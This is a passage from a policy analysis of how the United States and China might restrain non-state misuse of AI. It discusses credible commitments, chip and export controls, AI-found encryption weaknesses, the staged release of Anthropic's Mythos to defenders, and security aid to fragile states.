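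O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts that anyone can verify compliance well. States have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon's partial remedies are to screen people who want to use advanced tools for synthesising genetic material and to have society monitor what top scientists do. Even these are likely to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and O'Hanlon ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement. The Chinese contributors are more hopeful that cooperation on misuse can survive the wider rivalry. Xiao, too, though, finds the obstacles more political than technical, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue.

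### Making restraint believable

A government that promises to hold back its most dangerous models has to convince a rival that expects it to cheat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could assure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their methods also apply to a promise to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, and some should work better for that purpose.

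The simplest way for a state to make its promise credible is to make it publicly, so that breaking it damages the government's reputation. Patell and Guest call this tying hands. A state can also show that it is serious by spending money now or committing to spend it later. In the setting Patell and Guest consider, such spending proves little, because a state that planned to dominate the world would gladly pay the same amount to avoid suspicion. A large payment is more informative when the promise is about misuse, because a state that breaks it gains only some customers and influence. But the payment has to be for something the state would not otherwise buy, which rules out better security for its own model weights.

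Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers by keeping its word. For example, a state could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize the chips if the state broke the agreement. In the restriction game with a mild threat (*h* = 2), a state gained 1 by releasing alone. Suppose each state deposits chips worth 1.5 and forfeits them if it releases while the other restricts. A state that releases alone then loses 0.5, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Each state must still be 80% sure that the other will restrict for restricting to be worthwhile, but a deposit of 3 lowers that to 50%. The host would need a way to tell a deliberate release from a theft, because a government accused of breaking its promise would surely blame hackers.

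A more drastic method is to make misuse impossible, which could mean removing dangerous capabilities from a model before its public release. Patell and Guest point out that such capabilities may arise as a by-product of general ability, and that methods for verifying their absence are immature.

Intentions can also change after a promise, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In May 2025, for example, the Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's rule on AI chip exports two days before it was due to take effect. Regular meetings help a little, because each side can see whether the other's aims have changed. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do. The proposal is meant to support a broader regime to restrain AI development, but each side would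 also learn from the updates which models most need protection from thieves and which are most worth stealing.

### A nonproliferation treaty for AI

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly allow only states that met the standards of a new International AI Agency to import large quantities of the most advanced chips. New generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so a state could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from just six companies, followed by random audits and security features on the chips.

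This is only partly a scheme for rivals. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. China could in principle gain access by meeting the standards, but the countries that control the chip supply would have written those standards.

Another part of the NPT fits joint restriction better. The nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised not to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it. That draft treaty is much stricter, since it would stop its own members from building superintelligence. For non-state misuse, a promise not to transfer may be enough, provided the states can agree on what counts as a transfer, given that companies sell access to their models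 every day. Publishing the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen is the clearest case, and secretly giving them to a proxy is the hardest to detect.

### A cartel of two

A restriction designed by the United States and China could leave other states with no say and less technology. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement would face the charge long made against the NPT, that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that India and many countries of the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms.

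Supporters can reply that several of these countries are already adopting similar rules on their own. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese framework both single out systems trained with around 10²⁶ operations, and a framework from the Emirati company G42 increases scrutiny as capabilities grow. Poorer countries also have good reason to want less misuse because, according to Qi, they are more exposed to it.

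How unfair the arrangement is depends on what it restricts. Chip controls burden the states that import chips. A ban on publishing the weights of a model with virologist-level skill would first burden the companies able to build one, most of them American or Chinese, though users elsewhere who rely on free downloads would also lose access. The United States and China could offer other countries supervised access and help with defences in return for joining. If they offered nothing, a third country would have little reason to join.

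### Counting software

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI does not suit the methods of arms control, which count weapons and cap their number. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. (By their own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section in which this passage appears.)

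The usual reply is to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000 chips if a state is deliberately hiding them.

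Such figures matter for a treaty that limits what states may build, but much less for keeping AI from terrorists, who could run a downloaded model on far too few chips for a satellite to notice. Joint restriction doesn't require anyone to count software or find every chip. It allows each power to keep its models, so a secret data centre breaks no promise unless something leaks from it. Publishing weights is a public act, so rivals can see it. Where a company offers its model to foreign users, a rival's experts can open an account and test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. They cannot test from outside how well the company guards the weights.

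### A rival that cheats

Dodge and Hochberg's main objection is that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They infer this mostly from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. But the German and Soviet governments cheated to obtain weapons for themselves. The Chinese government would gain no weapon it lacked by letting terrorists have a model that can design pathogens, and it would put its own cities at risk. The temptation to cheat is more commercial, because Chinese companies could win users by publishing models that their American competitors hold back.

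Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, avoids the problem by not asking for a binding promise. Each country would improve its safeguards because it believes its own security requires them, whatever the other does. Sheehan calls trust between them "both unrealistic and unnecessary". They would share methods that add much more to safety than to capability. Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, Sheehan would walk away.

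Cheating can't undermine this approach because neither side promises anything, but for the same reason it produces only the restraint that each side already wants. That may be enough for safeguards on hosted models, which protect the host country's own people. It is less likely to suffice for open weights, where the developer's country gets the benefits and much of the harm may fall elsewhere, as it did for the distant state in the restriction game. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and regards a nonproliferation treaty as a more ambitious alternative.

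Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt to development without a robust way to detect violations and deny their benefits. A red line on open weights meets only the first half of that requirement, because a violation is public but the released model can't be recalled. To prevent violations, each side would have to test its most capable models before publishing them and share enough of the results to convince the other, which would reveal something about how capable those models are.

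## The case for keeping a lead and withholding from rivals

Under joint restriction, each power would have to show the other something about its most capable models. People who would rather keep a lead think this gives away too much. They see the threat from non-state groups as a reason to share less, because whatever a rival receives may end up with criminals or terrorists.

### How a shared capability could reach attackers

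Thieves could steal a shared model from the rival, an insider could leak it, or the rival's government could give it to a proxy. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft each year is 5% for the model's developer and 15% for a less careful rival. Once both hold the model, the yearly chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is about 19%, nearly four times the original risk.

Sharing with China could also help non-state groups in another way, because Chinese developers publish most of their models. If one of them learned from an American partner how to make a model better at finding software flaws, it might build that skill into its next release, which anyone could download. This could happen without any hostility or carelessness on China's part. The argument applies to sharing weights, hacking tools and training methods, but hardly at all to an emergency contact line, which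 would not give a thief any software to run.

Safety cooperation could also give rivals access to intellectual property. In May 2026, after the Trump administration announced plans for talks with China on AI, Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, as saying "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and seeing a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". Blumenthal did not rule out a dialogue but saw no path to one at the time. Senators' views did not divide neatly by party, as James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks.

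Blumenthal's worry applies most to joint testing, because testers learn how to get more out of a model. Officials who share information about a ransomware gang reveal little that a company could sell. A company can also try to copy a rival's model without attending any talks, by training its own model on the rival's outputs, which is called distillation.

### What a lead buys

In the May interview that Lawder reported, Treasury Secretary Bessent credited the American lead with getting the two countries to discuss AI at all. A state that is behind may negotiate because it wants the leader's chips or fears what the leader's models could do to its networks. Nobody can test Bessent's claim, though, and the lead may also make the weaker side suspect that a limit on dangerous models is meant to keep it in second place.

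In November Bessent made the stronger claim that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The argument is that the owner of the better model can find and repair a flaw before anyone with a weaker model finds it. A company with a lead can also delay a release for more tests, while one level with its competitors would lose customers by waiting.

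A lead protects only the people who can use the better model or receive the software repairs it makes possible. An American bank with access to Mythos is safer, but a hospital in a poor country is no safer until it receives the repairs and installs them. A lead also doesn't take weaker models out of circulation, and many attackers need only a model good enough to break into a system that nobody has updated.

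The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from the summer of 2026, argues that American power has done more than treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It says that four countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most American allies have not because they expected the United States to defend them. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites. It concludes that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" and trust others to punish attackers.

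The nuclear comparison does not extend to gangs. A promise of protection gives Japan a reason not to build a bomb, but states have nothing similar to offer a ransomware group. The attack on Taiwan is a good argument for better defences, but it happened while the United States was ahead. The main proposals for joint restriction would let each power keep its defensive tools, so they do not call for the disarmament that the article argues against.

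### American controls on chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power for frontier models. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence.

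These controls can affect non-state groups only indirectly. With fewer chips, Chinese developers are likely to train weaker models, or to train equally good ones later. Because they publish most of their models, the ones that attackers can download are also likely to improve more slowly. This works only if a shortage of chips is what limits Chinese developers and nobody else publishes an equally good model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have helped keep American companies ahead, but that Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

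One way around the controls was to rent chips in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) lists China, Iran and Russia among the embargoed countries. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

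Exporters now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American investigators had been looking at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A criminal group could rent several dozen, which is far below the threshold. The rule would not apply at all if the group rented through a front company that was based in a country without an embargo and had no parent company in an embargoed one. Data centres will have to look harder at who owns their customers, which may expose some front companies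 as a side effect.

Iran is a partial exception because its government arms groups abroad. If Iranian companies cannot rent enough computing power to build capable models, the government has fewer capable domestic models to give those groups, though they can still download models from elsewhere.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule. In announcing it, BIS (2026) mentioned threats to national security and stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, but not non-state groups. The rule also formally abolished controls on certain model weights that were part of the Biden-era export rule, which the Trump administration had set aside in 2025. Licensing requirements would not have directly stopped thieves, but they could have discouraged companies from storing weights in poorly guarded places abroad. The US government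 can still cut off access to a particular model by order, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

### China's draft export controls

China has cited the non-state threat in proposing new export controls. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson who warned of harm to China and to humanity if non-state actors obtained AI systems that generate malicious code.

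The draft would ban exports of that technology outright. AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws would need a licence, as would the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) lists these as at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would also restrict systems that can coordinate 60 or more AI agents at once, to a set standard. This would cover something close to the swarms of hacking agents that Chan describes.

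For a small group, the exemptions matter more than the restrictions. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, and companies can get an automatic licence to open-source AI technology.

Rong works out how the draft's controls apply to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the open versions of Kimi and Qwen escape the controls in practice, while ERNIE 5.0 does not because its developer has kept it closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, also escapes because its weights are public. The draft is therefore stricter about the models that attackers would find hardest to get than about the ones they can already download.

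The ban on malicious-code technology is better aimed at misuse by non-state groups, because it would stop a Chinese security company from selling such a system to a foreign broker, who might sell it on to a gang. But an export control does not apply to sales inside China, and a skilled criminal may be able to build something similar from an open model. Most of the other AI provisions would hinder a foreign company or government trying to acquire Chinese technology, but make little difference to a group that only wanted to use it.

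### The weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, advocates of withholding gained a real case to point to. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Google reported similar but lesser progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

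The government's request in return is disputed. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research. Only a small team in close contact with the agency was to continue, according to the summary of the story by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also describes a request for a pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The agency pushed back on the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

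On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not name the affected systems (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), and US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

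Everyone received the warning and the remedy, but the methods were shared with very few people. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The companies that found the weaknesses told their government and began repairs before any known attack, which is roughly what advocates say a lead is for. If a less scrupulous laboratory had found them first, it might have told nobody. But ideas are harder to keep secret than chips. The companies said publicly that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards, so rivals already know to search among the older methods.

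For now, keeping the method secret mainly hinders states. If breaking the encryption takes a lot of computing power, a criminal gang couldn't do it even if it knew the method, but an intelligence agency that has stored years of intercepted messages could start on the most valuable ones. Gangs would become a danger later, once the method became cheaper to run or someone turned it into a tool.

The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts keeping the findings secret but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people come to trust encryption because it survives open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

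The case for a pause depends on whether China is more likely to steal the method or to find it alone. If China would soon find it anyway, defenders would lose time in a pause and gain little. A pause makes more sense if China could get the method only by theft, because each new result from an American company is one more thing to steal. Two American companies found weaknesses separately and a third is making progress, which supports Goldwasser's argument. However, all three have more computing power than their Chinese competitors, so a Chinese laboratory might take much longer. Goldwasser's argument also gives the leader a reason to keep going, since the first to find a weakness has the most time to prepare for it.

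The case also suggests that a leading state can do a lot without any agreement. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Whether withholding produces more open models

Withholding may push a rival to compete by giving its models away. A developer short of chips cannot serve many millions of users, but it can publish the weights and let others run the model on their own hardware. In the restriction game, this would increase what the rival gains by releasing alone. If that gain rises from 3 to 4 while the harm from attackers stays at 5, the rival must be 67% sure, instead of 50%, that the other side will restrict before it does so too. If the gain rises above 5, the rival releases whatever the other side does.

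Some evidence suggests that withholding provokes imitation. AsiaOne reports that Mythos's abilities prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Anthropic could refuse a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, but it cannot control the safeguards on a Chinese equivalent. Falling further behind might also make Chinese developers less careful, as it did the players in the race experiment.

Imitation is distinct from publication, though, and Chinese companies would have commercial reasons to publish even without American controls, because free or cheap models have won them users abroad. Reuters reported in July that the Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. American chip controls were in force at the time, so the objection would have predicted the opposite. The October draft is mixed evidence,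 because it tightens control over closed models but makes open release easier.

Looser chip controls also would not necessarily persuade Chinese developers to keep their models closed. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, which it could buy with licences, because it was building its own chips. If so, offering more chips of that kind or threatening to withhold them would give developers little reason to keep their models closed.

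### Misuse as a pretext

A government can also cite the danger of terrorism to justify a policy it wants for commercial or military reasons. One test is whether a measure covers what non-state groups would use, whoever supplies it. China's ban on exporting malicious-code technology passes this test at least in part, but its limit on models above 2 trillion parameters fails because it exempts models that anyone can download.

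Other parts of the Chinese draft have nothing to do with misuse. Twelve of its 40 technologies are for making solar panels. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defend the list as a way to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Rong traces the AI controls partly to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

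The American chip rule fails the same test, but it is hard to call the rule a pretext because BIS did not claim to be acting against non-state groups. The charge of pretext fits better when officials use the lead over China and the danger of misuse to support each other, as Bessent did in May when he promoted the talks and called America "the undisputed leader".

An export control can work even when the motives behind it are mixed, because a careless developer cannot train a dangerous model on a chip it never receives. But mixed motives do make cooperation harder. Five days after the Chinese draft appeared, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's protest against American measures. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that Washington might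 soon retaliate for the draft. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would test the détente between the two countries. If a government cites terrorism each time it restricts a sale, its rival may also come to discount sincere warnings.

The encryption warning is some evidence of American sincerity, because Chinese banks and ministries that use the older methods can act on it too. A government that cared only about relative gains would have preferred to leave them exposed. But Washington could hardly have warned millions of American users in secret, so the warning is weaker evidence than if it had had a choice.

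## The case for sharing defensive capabilities with selected states

In the encryption case, everyone received the fix, although only a few people had the method behind it. Supporters of selective sharing want states to make this kind of choice routinely, deciding for each capability who gets the tool itself, who gets only the repairs it produces, and who gets neither.

Supporters of sharing mainly argue that a state cannot protect itself through domestic defences alone. A gang can hijack thousands of poorly maintained computers in one country and use them to attack a hospital in another, whose government has no power to repair machines abroad. Better defences in the first country make those computers harder to hijack. They also protect organisations whose failure would affect other countries, such as a power company that exports electricity to its neighbours.

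Protecting only some states may just shift attacks to the others. Suppose a gang makes 100 attempts a year, spread evenly over ten states, and half succeed. If five of the states halve the success rate of attacks against them and the gang keeps the same targets, successful attacks fall from 50 to about 38. If the gang moves all its attempts to the other five states, it still succeeds 50 times.

That is a reason to include weak states, but each new recipient is another place a tool could leak from. If every recipient has a 1% chance each year of letting an outsider get the tool, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. Protection grows more slowly than this risk if the first 50 recipients include the firms whose software most of the world runs. Staged access means giving a capability first to vetted defenders or governments and only later,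 or never, to the public. It makes most sense when a few recipients can protect many other people.

### Allies and the release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began staged access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill also made it very good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most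 of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

Some security experts thought Anthropic was overselling Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes Bruce Schneier, who called the launch "very much a PR play" but agreed with the people who were panicking. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one known flaw is easier than searching a whole system and writing a working attack. But if small models can do part of this work, keeping Mythos from attackers limits them less than the launch suggested.

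Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the start of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The NSA had access too. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on launch day, even though the project had only about 50 recipients. Anthropic could at least cut off such users' access.

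Organisations outside the project soon asked to join. By 17 April, Indian firms including the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that senior European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to press for access.

The Chinese think tank made its request at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, part of a Track II dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises the New York Times account, adds that the White House National Security Council was alarmed. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The refusal was easy to justify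 because Mythos can attack networks as well as repair them, but it also denied the tool to Chinese hospitals and banks, whose computers a gang could hijack like any others.

The US government also had a say in which allies could use the model. Anthropic told foreign governments that it needed US clearance before giving them access, and Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Washington had blocked some of its earlier attempts to widen the project. In late April an administration official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, both because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to the federal government. Unlike a written warning, which can go to any number of allies, a hosted model takes up more computing power with each ally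 that uses it, and the giver may want that power for itself.

On 2 June Anthropic went ahead with the expansion, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't name the new partners. The Financial Times, as summarised by Capital Brief, listed Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and eleven other countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Australia's signals intelligence agency told Information Age that it welcomed the inclusion of the country's government and private companies.

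Ten days later, the June order barred foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said its other models would stay available, but Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost the Mythos access it had been offered only days before. The order affected even the NSA, which was using the latest version, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). When Washington partly relaxed the ban on 26 June, it restored access for about 100 organisations, all of them American.

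While the ban was in force, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", three diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a different lesson, that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

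Unreliable access could make nonproliferation harder if allies follow Carney's advice. Each country that builds its own frontier model has weights to guard and becomes another possible supplier to non-state groups. Fortune (2026) reported that the cut-off had increased foreign governments' worries about depending on American technology, though the EU had launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative before the order. New suppliers may take years to appear, since the models of France's Mistral lag behind American ones. Washington lifted the last of the June restrictions within three weeks, which limited the practical damage but did little to reassure allies that it wouldn't cut them off again.

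OpenAI chose broader access to a weaker tool. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which finds fewer flaws than Mythos, to thousands of vetted defenders. Anthropic has since widened access too. In August it opened Mythos 5 to more security teams (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it introduced three levels of access for which security professionals can apply. This kind of staged access depends less on which states a government considers friendly and more on whether applicants can prove what they do.

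### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

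The results for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, are less encouraging. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that all its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, have found in this software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
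| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others had only just received their reports. But repairs still lag behind reports. In May several maintainers told Anthropic they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

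Companies that used an ordinary Claude model on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could make the repairs themselves, whereas Anthropic had to report flaws in open-source code to the code's maintainers and wait for them to act. When a state chooses which allies to share with, their ability to repair flaws may therefore matter as much as their trustworthiness. An ally with access to Mythos but too few engineers will mostly accumulate a list of its own weaknesses, which attackers would want to steal. Paying maintainers may do more good than adding recipients. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and started a $35 million fund in August, but both sums are small compared with the $100 million in free use of Mythos.

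### Threatened and fragile states

The states least able to defend themselves got little direct access. None of the countries the Financial Times named is in Africa or Latin America. These states can still benefit indirectly, because Anthropic favoured organisations whose software many others use. One serious flaw on Anthropic's public list was in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many African and Asian countries use to collect data. Once the developers fix such a flaw, a ministry without access to Mythos can remove it by having someone install the new version.

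Many governments lack that person, so outside help has to include people and money. In 2022 the ransomware gang Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies, and the president declared a national emergency. The United States gave the country $25 million for cyber defence the following year. Spending part of that sum before the attack would have better fit the argument for hardening weak states, although nobody can know in advance which states a gang will target.

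American help with AI itself is mostly commercial. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models, applications and security measures. Chatham House observes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to multilateral ones, and cites data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Neither country is a fragile state. A government under attack from insurgents may want a team that can restore power more than a data centre.

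China has offered more training. In its 2023 concept paper for the Global Security Initiative, it promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years for people who work on security problems. In 2024 it promised African states 1 billion yuan in military grants and training for 6,000 soldiers and 1,000 police officers. Chinese companies' open-weight models are also free to download, and some governments prefer them to American products. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to worry about a sudden order from Washington, but it has no supplier watching for misuse.

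Defences against drones have gone to states that can pay. The US State Department approved a $1 billion sale of interceptors and radars to Qatar in 2022, and Saudi Arabia has fielded a Chinese laser weapon that shoots drones down. Poorer governments that face insurgents with cheap drones need equipment they can afford to lose, such as portable jammers, and they need soldiers trained to use it. But jammers block the link between a drone and its pilot, so they would do little against the self-guiding drones that AI may make possible.

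This help easily becomes a contest for influence. Whoever runs a country's cyber defences can see much of its network traffic and learn where it is weak, so each great power wants the job and fears its rival getting it. Training and equipment also tie the recipient to one supplier for spare parts, updates and advice. The recipient can gain by playing one power against the other, but it may also be harmed if Washington tells it to remove Chinese equipment that it cannot afford to replace.

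The contest is less zero-sum than one over ports or military bases. If China secures a network in a country that both powers trade with, gangs can no longer use it to attack American companies either. Each power could therefore accept some of the other's work in third countries, especially repairs to ordinary civilian systems. Both would find it far harder to accept a rival's technicians working on those countries' military communications.

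The risk of repression is a more serious objection. Software that detects intruders also reads traffic, and a tool that finds flaws in a ministry's phones can find the same flaws in journalists' phones. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. American law forbids aid to foreign security units credibly implicated in gross violations of human rights, but a government can move software between units more easily than it can move equipment such as helicopters. A donor that fears losing a client to its rival also has a reason not to ask how the police use the software. Repression can also produce recruits for the insurgents the aid was meant to stop.

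Aid can also reach attackers. Officials may sell it, a state that shelters a proxy may pass it on, or a faction may seize it when a government falls. Armed groups have captured donated weapons before. These dangers vary with what the donor gives. Repairs and training in restoring a hospital's computers are of little use to a secret police force or a gang. A donor that hosts a tool can record every request and end access after a coup. Copies of software that finds security flaws are the riskiest aid, because the donor cannot monitor their use or recall them. The case for helping fragile states is therefore strongest for repairs, recovery teams and supervised services, and weak for copies of the underlying tools.

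### What rivals can safely work on

Bucknall and colleagues consider what rivals could share even if they don't trust each other. They examine four areas of safety research for the risk that joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
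| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Check only claims about facts both sides already know, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | A state shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Codify shared knowledge and leave out sensitive national security practice |
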